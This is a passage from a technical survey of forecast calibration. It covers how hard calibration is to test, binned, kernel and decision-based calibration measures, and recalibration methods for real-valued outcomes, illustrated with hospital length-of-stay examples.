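4. Until some forecast appears twice, the data look the same in both worlds. As in the birthday problem, the first repeat takes roughly the square root of the number of possible forecasts, which halves the exponent.

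If 92,378 possible forecasts are equally common, the chance that at least one has repeated reaches 50% after about 360 cases. With 4 × 10¹³ possible forecasts, that takes nearly eight million cases.

This is a worst-case result for tests that must work on any forecaster. An analyst who knows that a model issues only 20 different forecasts can collect enough outcomes for each one. But assuming that errors vary smoothly from one forecast to the next does not avoid the lower bound, because with many classes, most forecasts have no close neighbours in the sample. Gopalan and colleagues prove the same bound for a measure that detects only smooth errors.

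Certifying that a given forecaster is calibrated is a different task from producing a calibrated one. For 100 classes, 10,000 cases are enough to calibrate the base-rate forecaster to an expected $D$ (the average total variation distance used earlier) of at most 0.05, but its forecasts are of little use.

Gopalan and colleagues therefore require that recalibration not raise the squared loss. Their procedure, like the one for multicalibration, repeatedly searches for a systematic error and corrects it. It identifies an error by finding a rule $w$ that assigns a direction to each forecast, such that outcomes deviate from the forecasts in that direction by at least $\beta$ on average. The number of corrections is at most proportional to $k/\beta^2$.

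The two worlds show why the search takes the most data. A method that must not lose any accuracy has to leave the forecasts unchanged in the first world, where no function of them has lower squared loss, but has to change them in the second. Until a forecast repeats, the data can't distinguish the two worlds. Methods that may lose some accuracy can work with less data, and the base-rate forecaster is the extreme case.

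In sequential forecasting, where outcomes may follow no fixed distribution, calibration can take many rounds to achieve, even when the forecasts need not be accurate. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites recent proofs by Peng and by Fishelson and colleagues that, with enough classes, the number of rounds needed to bring the calibration error down to $\varepsilon$ is exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

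### Binned calibration error

For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is the expected calibration error. Analysts estimate it by sorting the forecasts into bins, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the frequency of the event. They then average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

Wide bins can hide errors because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half of the cases in a bin have a forecast of 0.41 and a frequency of 0.49, and the other half have the reverse, both averages are 0.45 and the bin looks perfectly calibrated. Narrow bins hold few cases, so correct forecasts can look wrong by chance. Suppose 1,000 forecasts are all close to 0.5 and all match the true probabilities. The binned error is then about 0.04 on average with 100 cases in each bin, 0.12 with ten, and 0.5 with one.

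In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) work out how many bins best balance two sources of error. With $T$ cases and $m$ bins, the width of the bins contributes an error of about $1/m$ and chance contributes about $\sqrt{m/T}$. The two are equal when $m$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which gives an overall error of about $T^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

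If a forecaster's outputs vary continuously, no amount of data is enough to estimate the unbinned error reliably. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* with an event that happens in 75 percent of cases. A forecaster that always issues 0.75 is calibrated. If it instead issues 0.749 whenever the event is going to happen and 0.751 whenever it isn't, the expected calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.376, because the forecast now identifies the outcome. Any bin that contains both values still shows an error of almost zero.

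The problem is worse with several classes, because the bins must divide the space of whole forecasts. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, 2019) simulated forecasters with known true errors. The bias of the binned estimate grew with the number of classes, and even calibrated forecasters appeared to have large errors. A standard significance test based on the binned error also rejected calibrated forecasters too often.

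### Comparing outcomes with draws from the forecast

Kernel measures avoid bins by comparing cases in pairs. For classes, write $e_Y$ for the list that has a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 elsewhere, so that $e_Y - F$ is the forecast's error in one case. Take two independent cases, $(F,Y)$ and $(F',Y')$. The squared kernel calibration error of Widmann and colleagues, in its simplest form, is

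$$\mathrm{KCE}^2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\kappa(F,F')\,\langle e_Y - F,\; e_{Y'} - F'\rangle\bigr].$$

The angle brackets mean that the two errors are multiplied entry by entry and the results added, so the sum is positive when the errors point in the same direction. The weight $\kappa$, called a kernel, is close to 1 for similar forecasts and close to 0 for very different ones. The paper's experiments use $\kappa(F,F') = \exp(-\lVert F-F'\rVert/\nu)$, where $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

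Suppose two patients have the forecasts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), and both turn out to have disease 3. Their errors are (−0.5, −0.3, 0.8) and (−0.5, −0.2, 0.7), and the dot product is 0.87. With $\nu = 0.5$ the weight is 0.75, so the pair contributes about 0.66. If the second patient had disease 1 instead, the dot product would be −0.43 and the pair would contribute about −0.32.

A distribution calibrated forecaster's errors average to zero among the cases that share a forecast, so the positive and negative contributions cancel and the measure is zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the exponential one above, a measure of zero also implies that the forecaster is distribution calibrated.

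Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022), in *Calibration tests beyond classification*, extended the measure to any kind of outcome. Let $\hat Y$ again be an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast. A forecaster is distribution calibrated exactly when the pair $(F,Y)$ has the same distribution as $(F,\hat Y)$. To compare the two, choose a second kernel $g$ for the similarity of outcomes, such as the lengths of two hospital stays, and average

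$$\kappa(F,F')\,\bigl[g(Y,Y') - g(\hat Y,Y') - g(Y,\hat Y') + g(\hat Y,\hat Y')\bigr]$$

over pairs of cases and over the draws. If $g$ is 1 for identical classes and 0 otherwise, this reduces to the formula for classes.

Averaging over all pairs of distinct cases gives an unbiased estimate, but the computation grows with the square of the number of cases. A faster version puts each case in only one pair, which makes its estimates noisier.

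The weight $\kappa$ lets the test pool similar forecasts, which helps only if they tend to have similar errors. If disease 3 is more common than forecast for everyone with a forecast near (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the pairs' contributions add up, and a modest sample can reveal the problem even if no forecast repeats. The contributions cancel if the errors change direction at random from one forecast to the next, as they do in the world with one fixed outcome per forecast. The kernel measure is then almost zero and the test will usually pass a badly miscalibrated forecaster, so the exponential lower bound still holds.

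The measure's value depends on the kernel and has no natural unit, so Widmann and colleagues use it in a significance test of the hypothesis that the forecaster is calibrated. In the 2019 paper they simulated 10,000 data sets, each with 250 cases and ten classes, for each of three forecasters, one calibrated and two miscalibrated. Tests based on a large-sample approximation rejected the calibrated forecaster at about the intended rate and were good at detecting the miscalibrated ones. Tests whose error rate is guaranteed for any distribution were so conservative that they detected little miscalibration.

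The later paper fits a linear regression to 100 points. On 50 new points, the model's quantiles looked close to calibrated, but the kernel test rejected distribution calibration at the 5 percent level.

Failing to reject calibration is much weaker evidence than rejecting it, because the sample may be too small, or the errors may vary too quickly between neighbouring forecasts, for the test to detect them. Rejection doesn't show that the errors matter, since a large enough sample can reveal trivial ones. A p-value also doesn't bound the loss a clinic could suffer by trusting the forecasts.

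### Checking weaker conditions

Most practical checks test a necessary condition for distribution calibration. A forecaster that clearly fails such a check is not distribution calibrated, but one that passes may still have errors that cancel out in the check.

The standard tool for classifiers is the reliability diagram, the plot of outcome frequencies against forecast probabilities mentioned earlier. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Resin and colleagues note that checking modal calibration, which concerns whether the class forecast as most likely is in fact the most common, usually requires only a table of predicted against actual classes. They suggest checking it together with marginal and confidence calibration as a compromise between the effort and the strength of the check, though nobody has yet tried this combination in practice.

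For real-valued outcomes, the usual check is a histogram of the probability integral transform $F(Y)$, which should be flat under quantile calibration. A U shape means too many outcomes fall in the tails, so the forecasts are too narrow on the whole, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide. If the outcome is a whole number, such as days in hospital, $F$ rises in jumps, and the analyst has to replace each $F(Y)$ with a random number drawn from within the jump at $Y$ to get a flat histogram from correct forecasts. The hospital that forecast stays of 0–10 and 10–20 days would pass this check with any amount of data.

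### Why a better score is not enough

Log loss and pinball loss are easy to estimate and need no bins, but they don't measure calibration alone, because proper scores also reward refinement. The overconfident forecaster for skin lesions therefore has a lower log loss than the calibrated base rate (0.44 versus 0.50), just as it had a lower Brier score.

Pinball loss can mislead in the same way. In the hospital example, suppose another forecaster gives every patient the overall distribution of stays, half of which last 0–5 days and half 15–20. This forecaster is distribution calibrated, but its average pinball loss at the median is 3.75. The miscalibrated forecaster has a loss of only 1.25 because it separates short stays from long ones.

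A lower score shows better calibration if refinement has not changed, as when someone relabels the forecasts one-to-one, so that the same cases still share a forecast. More flexible recalibration methods can merge forecasts, and Widmann and colleagues point out that when such a method minimizes log loss, it is unclear whether it has traded calibration for accuracy.

### Measuring the harm to decisions

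A clinic cares about calibration errors because they can lead it to the wrong treatment. Hu and Wu measure these errors for yes-or-no outcomes by their effect on decisions. For a given decision, they calculate how much the average payoff would rise if the decision-maker replaced each forecast with the outcome's actual frequency when that forecast is given. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. This is the worst-case regret explained earlier, so it lies between the square of the expected calibration error and twice that error.

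A formula gives its value to within a factor of two. Let $p$ be the forecast, $c$ the corresponding frequency and $\mu$ a decision threshold, and write $(x)_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then compute

$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-\mu)_+\,\mathbf{1}\{p\le\mu\} + (\mu-c)_+\,\mathbf{1}\{p>\mu\}\bigr].$$

A case counts only if its forecast and frequency lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and it counts by the distance from its frequency to the threshold. The calibration decision loss is between this maximum and twice it. For the overconfident forecaster, the worst threshold is just below 0.8, where a third of the cases count by almost 0.3 each. The maximum is therefore 0.1, and the calibration decision loss is between 0.1 and 0.2.

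Hu and Wu show how to compute the measure for more than two classes with a linear program, in time polynomial in the number of classes and the number of distinct forecasts. This works if the frequencies are known, but a sample of cases only gives estimates of them.

Bairaktari and colleagues show that even for yes-or-no outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a calibration decision loss of at least 1/9 on a sample, however large the sample is. In their example, the forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts in a sample are the same, so with hindsight a rule could map each forecast to the outcome that followed it and never be wrong. Therefore, no measure can both limit the regret of everyone who acts on the exact forecasts and shrink to zero on samples from a calibrated forecaster.

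Rossellini and colleagues get around this by comparing the decision-maker with fewer alternative rules. Their cutoff calibration error is

$$\max_{I}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-p)\,\mathbf{1}\{p\in I\}]\,\bigr|,$$

where $I$ ranges over all intervals of forecasts. For a choice between two actions, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most twice this error, provided that the alternatives are monotone. These are rules that never switch from treating to waiting as the forecast rises, so in effect they only move the threshold. The authors defend the restriction with the example of someone who takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent, a rule nobody would follow.

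They also reject the distance from calibration. This measure is easier, and it can be estimated for yes-or-no outcomes, but it can be tiny even when the forecasts lead to terrible decisions. For the forecasts of 0.749 and 0.751, it is at most 0.001, yet someone who acts when the forecast is at least 0.75 would act in exactly the cases where the event never happens.

Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the alternative rules but change how the decision-maker uses the forecasts. The decision-maker randomly rounds each forecast to a grid with steps of $1/m$ before taking the best response. The rounding probabilities keep the average unchanged. With steps of 1/8, for example, a forecast of 0.30 becomes 0.375 with probability 0.4 and 0.25 with probability 0.6. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, applies a version of the formula above to the rounded forecasts and ignores errors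 smaller than one step. The value of $m$ is a power of two, chosen to balance the remaining error against the step size.

A user who rounds in this way has a regret of at most four times the measure, for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. This is "full" swap regret, because it allows any swap of actions, not only monotone ones. However, the comparison covers only rules that use the rounded forecasts, so it excludes a rule that distinguishes 0.749 from 0.751, which would do better in the earlier example. The bound can also be loose in practice. For clinic B, whose losses go up to 6, a measured value of 0.02 guarantees only that the regret is at most 0.48 per patient.

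The rates below are for yes-or-no outcomes and calibrated forecasters, and leave out constant factors.

| Measure | Regret it limits | Error with $T$ cases | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Any rule, exact forecasts | Does not shrink | Impossible |
| Binned calibration error | Any rule, rounded forecasts | $T^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| Cutoff calibration error | Monotone rules, exact forecasts | $T^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
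| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Any rule, rounded forecasts | $T^{-1/2}\log T$ | Somewhat over 4 times |

The soft-binned measure improves on the binned calibration error because random error in fewer bins affects it. Every bin's random error adds to the binned calibration error, but it adds to a decision loss only if it moves the bin's frequency across the threshold, which happens mostly in the few bins near the threshold. The total random error is then about $m/T$ instead of $\sqrt{m/T}$, so the grid can be much finer. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure with the same guarantee can have an error smaller than a multiple of $T^{-1/2}$, so only the logarithm could be improved. The logarithm is not negligible at ordinary sample sizes (it is about 9 for 10,000 cases), and we can't tell from the rates alone which measure is more precise.

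In the paper's simulations with 1,000 cases and a well-specified logistic regression, the soft-binned measure had a standard deviation of 0.003 across samples, compared with 0.011 for the binned error and 0.012 for the cutoff error. With a badly misspecified regression, its standard deviation was 0.034, compared with 0.015 for the cutoff error. When the researchers reversed the forecasts, issuing $1-p$ in place of $p$, the cutoff error no longer tracked the regret of a sample decision, while the soft-binned measure tracked it moderately well. The cutoff error seems good enough for a clinic that would only ever move its treatment threshold, but reversed or erratic forecasts require one of the other two measures. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes a ranking-based error and shows that it, too, can be estimated and is informative about decisions.

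*Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate $\Gamma$-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) notes that the calibration decision loss and the cutoff error were both developed for binary settings. The estimation rates in the table and the soft-binned measure's guarantee also apply only to binary settings. In the binary case, the soft-binned measure is small exactly when the distance from calibration is small, up to a square or a square root. Gopalan and colleagues' lower bound limits how far such results could extend, because any measure with a similar relationship for many classes takes exponentially many cases to estimate. A clinic whose decision depends only on whether a lesion is malignant can still add up the probabilities of the malignant diseases and apply the binary measures to the total.

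## Recalibrating forecasts of real-valued outcomes after training

A buyer can correct a model's miscalibrated forecasts without retraining the model. Recalibration fits a second, usually much smaller model that turns each forecast into a better calibrated one. The second model should learn from a calibration set, which contains cases with known outcomes that were not used to train the first model. For real-valued outcomes such as lengths of stay, the second model has to reshape a whole distribution. Methods differ mainly in how much the correction can vary from one forecast to the next.

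### One correction for every forecast

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, introduced a widely used method that relabels the quantiles of every forecast in the same way. If only 80 of 100 outcomes in the calibration set fall below their forecasts' 95 percent quantiles, each forecast's 95 percent quantile is relabeled as its 80 percent quantile, and its new 95 percent quantile is higher.

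1. For each calibration case, compute $F(Y)$, the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than the one that occurred.
2. For each level $p$, let $R(p)$ be the fraction of these values that are at most $p$. Isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing function, turns the fractions into a curve.
3. Replace each new forecast $F(y)$ with $R(F(y))$.

If $R$ matches the true distribution of $F(Y)$, the recalibrated forecasts are quantile calibrated. The method learns only one curve, so it needs little data. With 500 independent calibration cases, every estimated fraction is within about 0.06 of its true value with 95 percent probability, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality.

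Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon tested the method on eight benchmark data sets from the UCI repository. They measured error as the squared differences between each quantile level and the fraction of outcomes below that quantile. For a neural network, the error fell on all eight data sets, from 0.205 to 0.017 in the worst case. For Bayesian linear regression, it fell on six and rose slightly on two. The researchers recommend fitting the curve on a separate calibration set, but in these experiments they fitted it on the model's training data and saw no significant overfitting.

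They also simulated a shop that orders perishable groceries using a recalibrated network's demand forecasts. The shop earned \$61,690, versus \$60,894 and \$60,082 when it used two other ways of estimating uncertainty. The comparison doesn't include the same network before recalibration, so it can't show how much of the gain came from recalibration.

The method cannot deliver distribution calibration, because different forecasts may need different corrections. Recall the hospital whose patients with the 0–10 forecast stay 0 to 5 days, while those with the 10–20 forecast stay 15 to 20. The correct curves for the two forecasts are

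$$R_{0\text{–}10}(p) = \min(2p,\,1) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{10\text{–}20}(p) = \max(2p-1,\,0).$$

Their average is $p$ at every level, so quantile recalibration, which pools the two groups, leaves both forecasts unchanged. The hospital would still reserve no beds and lose twice what it computed.

According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), the largest reduction in average log loss that such a curve can achieve is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of $F(Y)$ and the uniform distribution. In the hospital, that divergence is zero for the pooled patients. Within each group, $F(Y)$ covers only half the range from 0 to 1, so a separate curve for each forecast would lower the log loss by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 per patient.

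### Letting the correction depend on the forecast

Separate curves need far more data. If 500 calibration cases were split equally among ten different forecasts, each curve would have 50 cases, and the bound of 0.06 would grow to 0.19. With a neural network, most forecasts would have only one case. Song and colleagues therefore let similar forecasts share information. Their method, GP-Beta, applies to models whose forecasts are normal distributions, and it chooses a curve for each forecast based on that forecast's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

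The curves come from a family with three parameters, first developed to recalibrate yes-or-no classifiers. A forecast probability $q = F(y)$ becomes

$$\beta(q) = \frac{e^{c}q^{a}}{e^{c}q^{a} + (1-q)^{b}}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$, the forecast stays the same. A positive $c$ moves the forecast towards lower values. For example, $c = \ln 3$ turns the old median into the 75 percent quantile. Raising $a$ and $b$ together narrows the forecast. With $a = b = 2$ and $c = 0$, the interval between the old 10 and 90 percent quantiles contains 97.6 percent of the probability instead of 80 percent. Values of $a$ and $b$ below 1 widen the forecast, and unequal values skew it.

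GP-Beta learns how $a$, $b$ and $c$ should change with $\mu$ and $\sigma$. It models the three parameters with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that tend to take similar values at nearby inputs. The inputs here are forecasts, and a kernel measures how similar two forecasts are. The parameters can be correlated, and exponential functions keep $a$ and $b$ positive.

Fitting has four steps.

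1. Run the base model on the training cases and record each mean, standard deviation and outcome.
2. Choose a small number $m$ of artificial forecasts, called inducing points. The Gaussian process's values at these points stand in for its values everywhere, which avoids a calculation involving every pair of cases.
3. Adjust the inducing points and the process to make the observed outcomes likely. The exact likelihood is intractable, so the method maximizes a lower bound on it, estimated with random draws of $a$, $b$ and $c$.
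4. For a new forecast, draw many values of the three parameters, apply each resulting curve and average the reshaped densities.

Each training step takes time proportional to $m^3$, plus the number of cases in the batch times the number of random draws. Recalibrating one new forecast takes time proportional to $m^2$ plus the number of draws. Song and colleagues used at most 64 inducing points and 64 draws, which is manageable on a personal computer. The method is harder to program than a single isotonic curve. Its three parameters also can't produce every shape, so even with unlimited data it reaches distribution calibration only if the correct curves belong to the family.

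The paper tests the benefit of a varying correction on 360 synthetic points, drawn equally from two straight lines, $y = 0.5x$ and $y = 0$, with random noise. Ordinary least squares fits one line between the two and forecasts a normal distribution around it. These forecasts were already close to quantile calibrated, so isotonic recalibration barely changed their distribution functions, although it made the densities jagged. GP-Beta, with 32 inducing points, recovered the two separate peaks where the lines are far apart and the single dense region where they cross. The test favours the method because, with a single input and a sloping fitted line, each forecast mean corresponds to exactly one input.

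Song and colleagues then combined four base models with six UCI data sets of 442 to 19,735 cases. With 64 inducing points, GP-Beta lowered the log loss on the test data in 20 of the 24 combinations, left it unchanged in two and raised it slightly or moderately in two. With 32 inducing points, it lowered the log loss in only 16 and raised it in six. Isotonic recalibration lowered it in seven. Some of the results with 64 points were:

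| Base model and data | Log loss before | After isotonic recalibration | After GP-Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, energy | 18.09 | 7.10 | 5.25 |
| Least squares, Boston housing | 3.04 | 3.20 | 2.83 |
| Gaussian process, strength | 3.08 | 3.31 | 3.08 |
| Least squares, diabetes | 5.37 | 5.78 | 5.38 |
| Least squares, forest fires | 1.94 | 2.22 | 2.25 |
| Gaussian process, forest fires | 1.84 | −0.41 | 1.63 |

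The isotonic result in the last row is probably an accident. About half of the outcomes in the forest-fire data are exactly zero, and a step in the isotonic curve that happens to fall at zero produces a very high density there. The pinball loss of the same forecasts rose from 56 to 122.

The first row also looks less impressive by other measures. On the energy data, GP-Beta raised the neural network's pinball loss from about 110,200 to 112,000, while isotonic recalibration lowered it to 98,100. GP-Beta also raised the squared error of the mean by about a fifth. Song and colleagues suggest that large data sets may need more inducing points.

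The GP-Beta experiments used the same cases to fit the base models and the calibrators. A flexible model usually fits its training data better than new data, so a calibrator fitted only to the training data tends to underestimate the model's errors. The improvements are still real, because the scores come from separate test cases, but the experiments don't show how well GP-Beta would do with a calibration set kept out of training.

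### Learning the outcome distribution from a few features

Kuleshov and Deshpande drop the special family of curves. They describe each forecast by a few numbers, called features, and learn the distribution of outcomes given those numbers. For a forecast that is a normal distribution, the mean and variance would be enough. Their experiments use the nine quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.9, which they can compute for any forecast, including one that consists of random draws.

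1. Run the base model on the calibration set and compute the nine quantiles of each forecast.
2. Train a small neural network that takes these nine numbers and a level $\tau$, and returns a value. Draw $\tau$ at random during training, and penalize the difference between the returned value and the outcome with the pinball loss at level $\tau$.
3. For a new forecast, compute its nine quantiles and run the network at many levels. The returned values are the quantiles of the recalibrated forecast.

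Training with the pinball loss at every quantile level moves the network's predictions towards the full distribution of outcomes among cases with the same features. GP-Beta is a special case of this framework in which the features are the parameters of a normal distribution and the second model is a Gaussian process trained on log loss.

The correction can now differ between forecasts in any way the network can learn. In one of the paper's examples, half of the outcomes fall outside a model's 90 percent intervals. Quantile recalibration replaces every 90 percent interval with the model's original 99 percent interval. The new method leaves narrow intervals unchanged and widens the wide ones, so its intervals have the right coverage and are narrower than those from quantile recalibration.

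The calibration argument uses the score decomposition. Let $C$ be the distribution of outcomes given the original forecast $F$, and let $R(F)$ be the recalibrated forecast. If the features identify $F$, no recalibrator can have a lower expected score than $C$. The score of $R(F)$ exceeds this minimum by

$$\mathbb{E}[S(R(F),Y)] - \mathbb{E}[S(C,Y)] = \text{calibration term} + \text{grouping loss}.$$

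The grouping loss arises when $R$ gives the same forecast to cases with different values of $C$. Neither term can be negative, so if the network's score is within $\delta$ of the minimum, its calibration term is at most $\delta$.

The result therefore depends on how well the network learns the distribution, and the argument gives no value for $\delta$. A user can estimate the network's score from held-out data, but not the minimum, and so can't measure $\delta$ directly. Wessel and Allen (2026) point out in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* that this method and GP-Beta rely on fairly strong modelling assumptions and have no finite-sample calibration guarantee.

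The choice of score also affects what a small $\delta$ guarantees. With log loss, the average total variation distance $D$ between the recalibrated forecasts and the outcome frequencies is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. A $\delta$ of 0.02 gives a $D$ of at most 0.1, which limits the regret of any user whose losses are bounded. A small pinball loss does not limit regret in this way. Suppose a forecast puts all its probability on a patient staying 14.9 days, and the patient stays 15.1. The pinball loss, averaged over all levels, is only 0.1. But if a hospital loses 10 when a patient without a reserved bed stays more than 15 days, it would expect to lose nothing by not reserving a bed, and would actually lose 10.

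For the experiments, Kuleshov and Deshpande held out 15 percent of the training data for recalibration, up to a maximum of 500 cases. They compared three methods by average pinball loss. Some of the results were:

| Base model and data | Before | Quantile recalibration | GP-Beta | Density estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear regression, yacht | 2.43 | 2.37 | 1.27 | 0.35 |
| Bayesian linear regression, bank | 17.4 | 16.6 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
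| Bayesian linear regression, wine | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bayesian neural network, yacht | 1.53 | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Bayesian neural network, Boston | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| Deep ensemble, yacht | 4.60 | 4.93 | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Deep ensemble, mpg | 3.55 | 5.20 | 3.93 | 3.53 |

The first row shows by far the largest improvement. Recalibration can remove only the calibration term, so a drop of 2.08 means most of the original loss came from miscalibration. The average error of the point predictions also fell, from 6.17 to 0.90, so much of this miscalibration was in the centre of the forecasts rather than their width. In effect, the recalibrator acted as a second regression that replaced the linear model's straight line with a curve. Most of the other gains were small, and a few differences between methods are within the reported uncertainty.

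Deep ensembles, which average the forecasts of several neural networks, were harder to recalibrate. Quantile recalibration made their forecasts clearly worse on three data sets. Density estimation never raised their pinball loss, but on the mpg data it barely lowered the loss, and the error of the point predictions rose from 7.66 to 9.01. On the yacht data, the recalibrated ensemble still had twelve times the loss of the recalibrated linear regression. Either the ensemble's forecasts distinguished poorly between the yachts, which recalibration can't fix, or the recalibration network learned too little from the held-out cases. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, and they don't measure distribution calibration itself.

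### What the features leave out

Nine quantiles are enough to tell normal forecasts apart, but other forecasts can differ and still share the same nine. The recalibrator then treats them as the same forecast. This does not harm calibration. If the recalibrated forecast is the true distribution of outcomes given the nine quantiles, it is distribution calibrated for the same reason that the base-rate forecaster is.

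Recalibration can lose refinement by giving the same forecast to cases that the original forecasts correctly distinguished. Suppose half of a hospital's patients get the forecast "uniform on 4 to 6 days", and the other half get a forecast with two equally likely ranges, 0 to 2 days and 8 to 10 days. Both forecasts are correct and have a mean of 5 days. If the mean is the only feature the recalibrator uses, it issues every patient the same forecast, with a probability of 0.25 for 0 to 2 days, 0.5 for 4 to 6 days and 0.25 for 8 to 10 days.

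Reserving a bed costs 4 in this hospital, and a stay of more than 7 days without a reserved bed costs 10. With the original forecasts, the hospital reserves beds only for the second group, and its average loss is 2. With the merged forecast, the chance of a long stay is 0.25 for everybody, so the best response is to reserve no beds. The hospital computes an average loss of 2.5 and incurs 2.5. It has an accurate loss estimate and no regret relative to rules that use the new forecast, but it was better off before. (The paper's proof that recalibration does not raise the loss in the long run assumes that leaving the forecasts alone is one of the options, which it isn't here.)

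Summarizing each forecast by nine quantiles is most likely to lose information about the tail. Two forecasts can agree up to the 90 percent quantile while one allows stays of up to 20 days and the other up to 100. The recalibrator receives the same inputs for both, so it gives both the same chance of a very long stay. More features would help, but the network would then have more parameters to fit from the same 500 cases.

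Wessel and Allen tested the density-estimation method on rare outcomes. Each week, they recalibrated a neural network's day-ahead forecasts of hourly German electricity prices on the previous 182 days. They paid special attention to negative prices, which occur when generation exceeds demand. They checked whether the negative prices that occurred followed the part of each forecast below zero, as they would if the forecaster were distribution calibrated.

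They scored overall accuracy with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels. The last column is for their own method.

| | No recalibration | Quantile recalibration | Density estimation | Outcome-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, euros per MWh | 2.65 | 2.67 | 2.78 | 2.70 |
| Calibration error, all prices | 0.0009 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
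| Calibration error, negative prices | 0.061 | 0.064 | 0.129 | 0.005 |

Density estimation slightly improved the pooled check but doubled the error for negative prices, so it did not produce distribution calibration here. Scarce data may be part of the reason. A 182-day window has 4,368 hourly prices, and only about 150 would be negative even at the 2020 rate of 3.4 percent. The method did better on UCI and similar benchmark data, where it improved calibration within five ranges of the outcome and made overall calibration only marginally worse.

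Outcome-conditional recalibration divides the possible outcomes into ranges and fits a separate quantile curve within each. It then rescales the forecasts so that the average probability of each range matches its frequency. For the first hospital, dividing the stays at 10 days would repair both forecasts, because each lies entirely on one side of that cutoff. But when forecasts overlap within a range, their errors can still cancel. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) focuses on a single cutoff chosen in advance. On eight UCI data sets, its method lowered the average calibration error above the cutoff for models trained with each of three objectives.

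Other researchers let the correction depend on the input. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) uses a calibration set to estimate the distribution of $F(Y)$ at each input. A perfect estimate would give individual calibration, which finite data alone can't guarantee.

### What finite data can guarantee

A single correction for all forecasts can have a finite-sample guarantee, but usually only for the pooled condition. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) aims for such a guarantee when recalibrating models that produce only random draws. It warns that making the correction local by giving more weight to calibration cases near the new one can invalidate the exact guarantee unless the procedure is carefully constructed.

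*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (Allen, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee about distribution calibration itself. The guarantee holds regardless of the base model's quality, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. However, it applies to a band of distributions rather than a single forecast.

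The simplest version sorts the cases into bins, for example by the mean of the model's forecast. The bins must not depend on the calibration outcomes. Suppose a new patient falls in a bin with 19 calibration patients, 12 of whom stayed at most five days. With the new patient included, the share who stayed at most five days will be 12/20 = 0.60 if the new patient stays longer than that and 13/20 = 0.65 otherwise. These two shares are the edges of the band at five days, and the same calculation at every other length of stay gives the rest of the band.

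The distribution of all 20 stays lies inside the band and is calibrated, because to someone who knows the 20 lengths but not which patient had which, each is equally likely to be the new patient's. The hospital cannot issue this distribution as a forecast, because it depends on the stay the hospital is trying to predict. It can instead issue the share among the 19 calibration patients, 12/19 = 0.63, which also lies inside the band, or the band's midpoint, but neither is guaranteed to be calibrated.

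The band has a height of $1/(m+1)$ in a bin with $m$ calibration cases, or 0.05 in the example. Such a narrow band can give a false impression of precision, because the guarantee averages over the random choice of both the calibration set and the new patient, while a hospital would normally use one calibration set for many patients. If half of all patients in the bin stay at most five days, the band from a sample of 19 contains the true value of 0.5 only 35 percent of the time. The standard error of the sample proportion is about 0.11, more than twice the height of the band. Reducing it to 0.05 requires 100 calibration cases in every bin.

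The band also provides prediction intervals. For 90 percent coverage with 19 calibration patients, the interval runs from the shortest stay to the longest. The new stay has one chance in 20 of being the shortest of all 20 and one in 20 of being the longest, so the interval contains it at least 90 percent of the time. With fewer than 19 patients, the interval would have no upper or lower limit. Allen and colleagues prove that the coverage holds even among cases with the same calibrated distribution, not only over all cases pooled. This guarantee is also an average over calibration sets.

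They also prove that only binning guarantees distribution calibration on the fitting data for every possible data set. Any such procedure divides the cases into groups and gives each group the distribution of its own outcomes. With ten bins, it can issue only ten different forecasts. Fewer bins give vaguer forecasts, and more bins give noisier ones. But because the forecasts repeat, the hospital can check each one directly against later outcomes.

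*CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* (Toccaceli, 2026) chooses the bins by how well they predict. The method sorts the cases by a single input and forecasts each outcome from the other outcomes in its bin. An exact search finds the boundaries with the lowest total CRPS, in time proportional to the number of bins times the square of the number of cases. Cross-validation sets the number of bins, because adding bins almost always improves the score on the fitting data. In a simulation with 1,000 cases, where the variance grew sixteenfold across the range of the input, cross-validation chose six bins.

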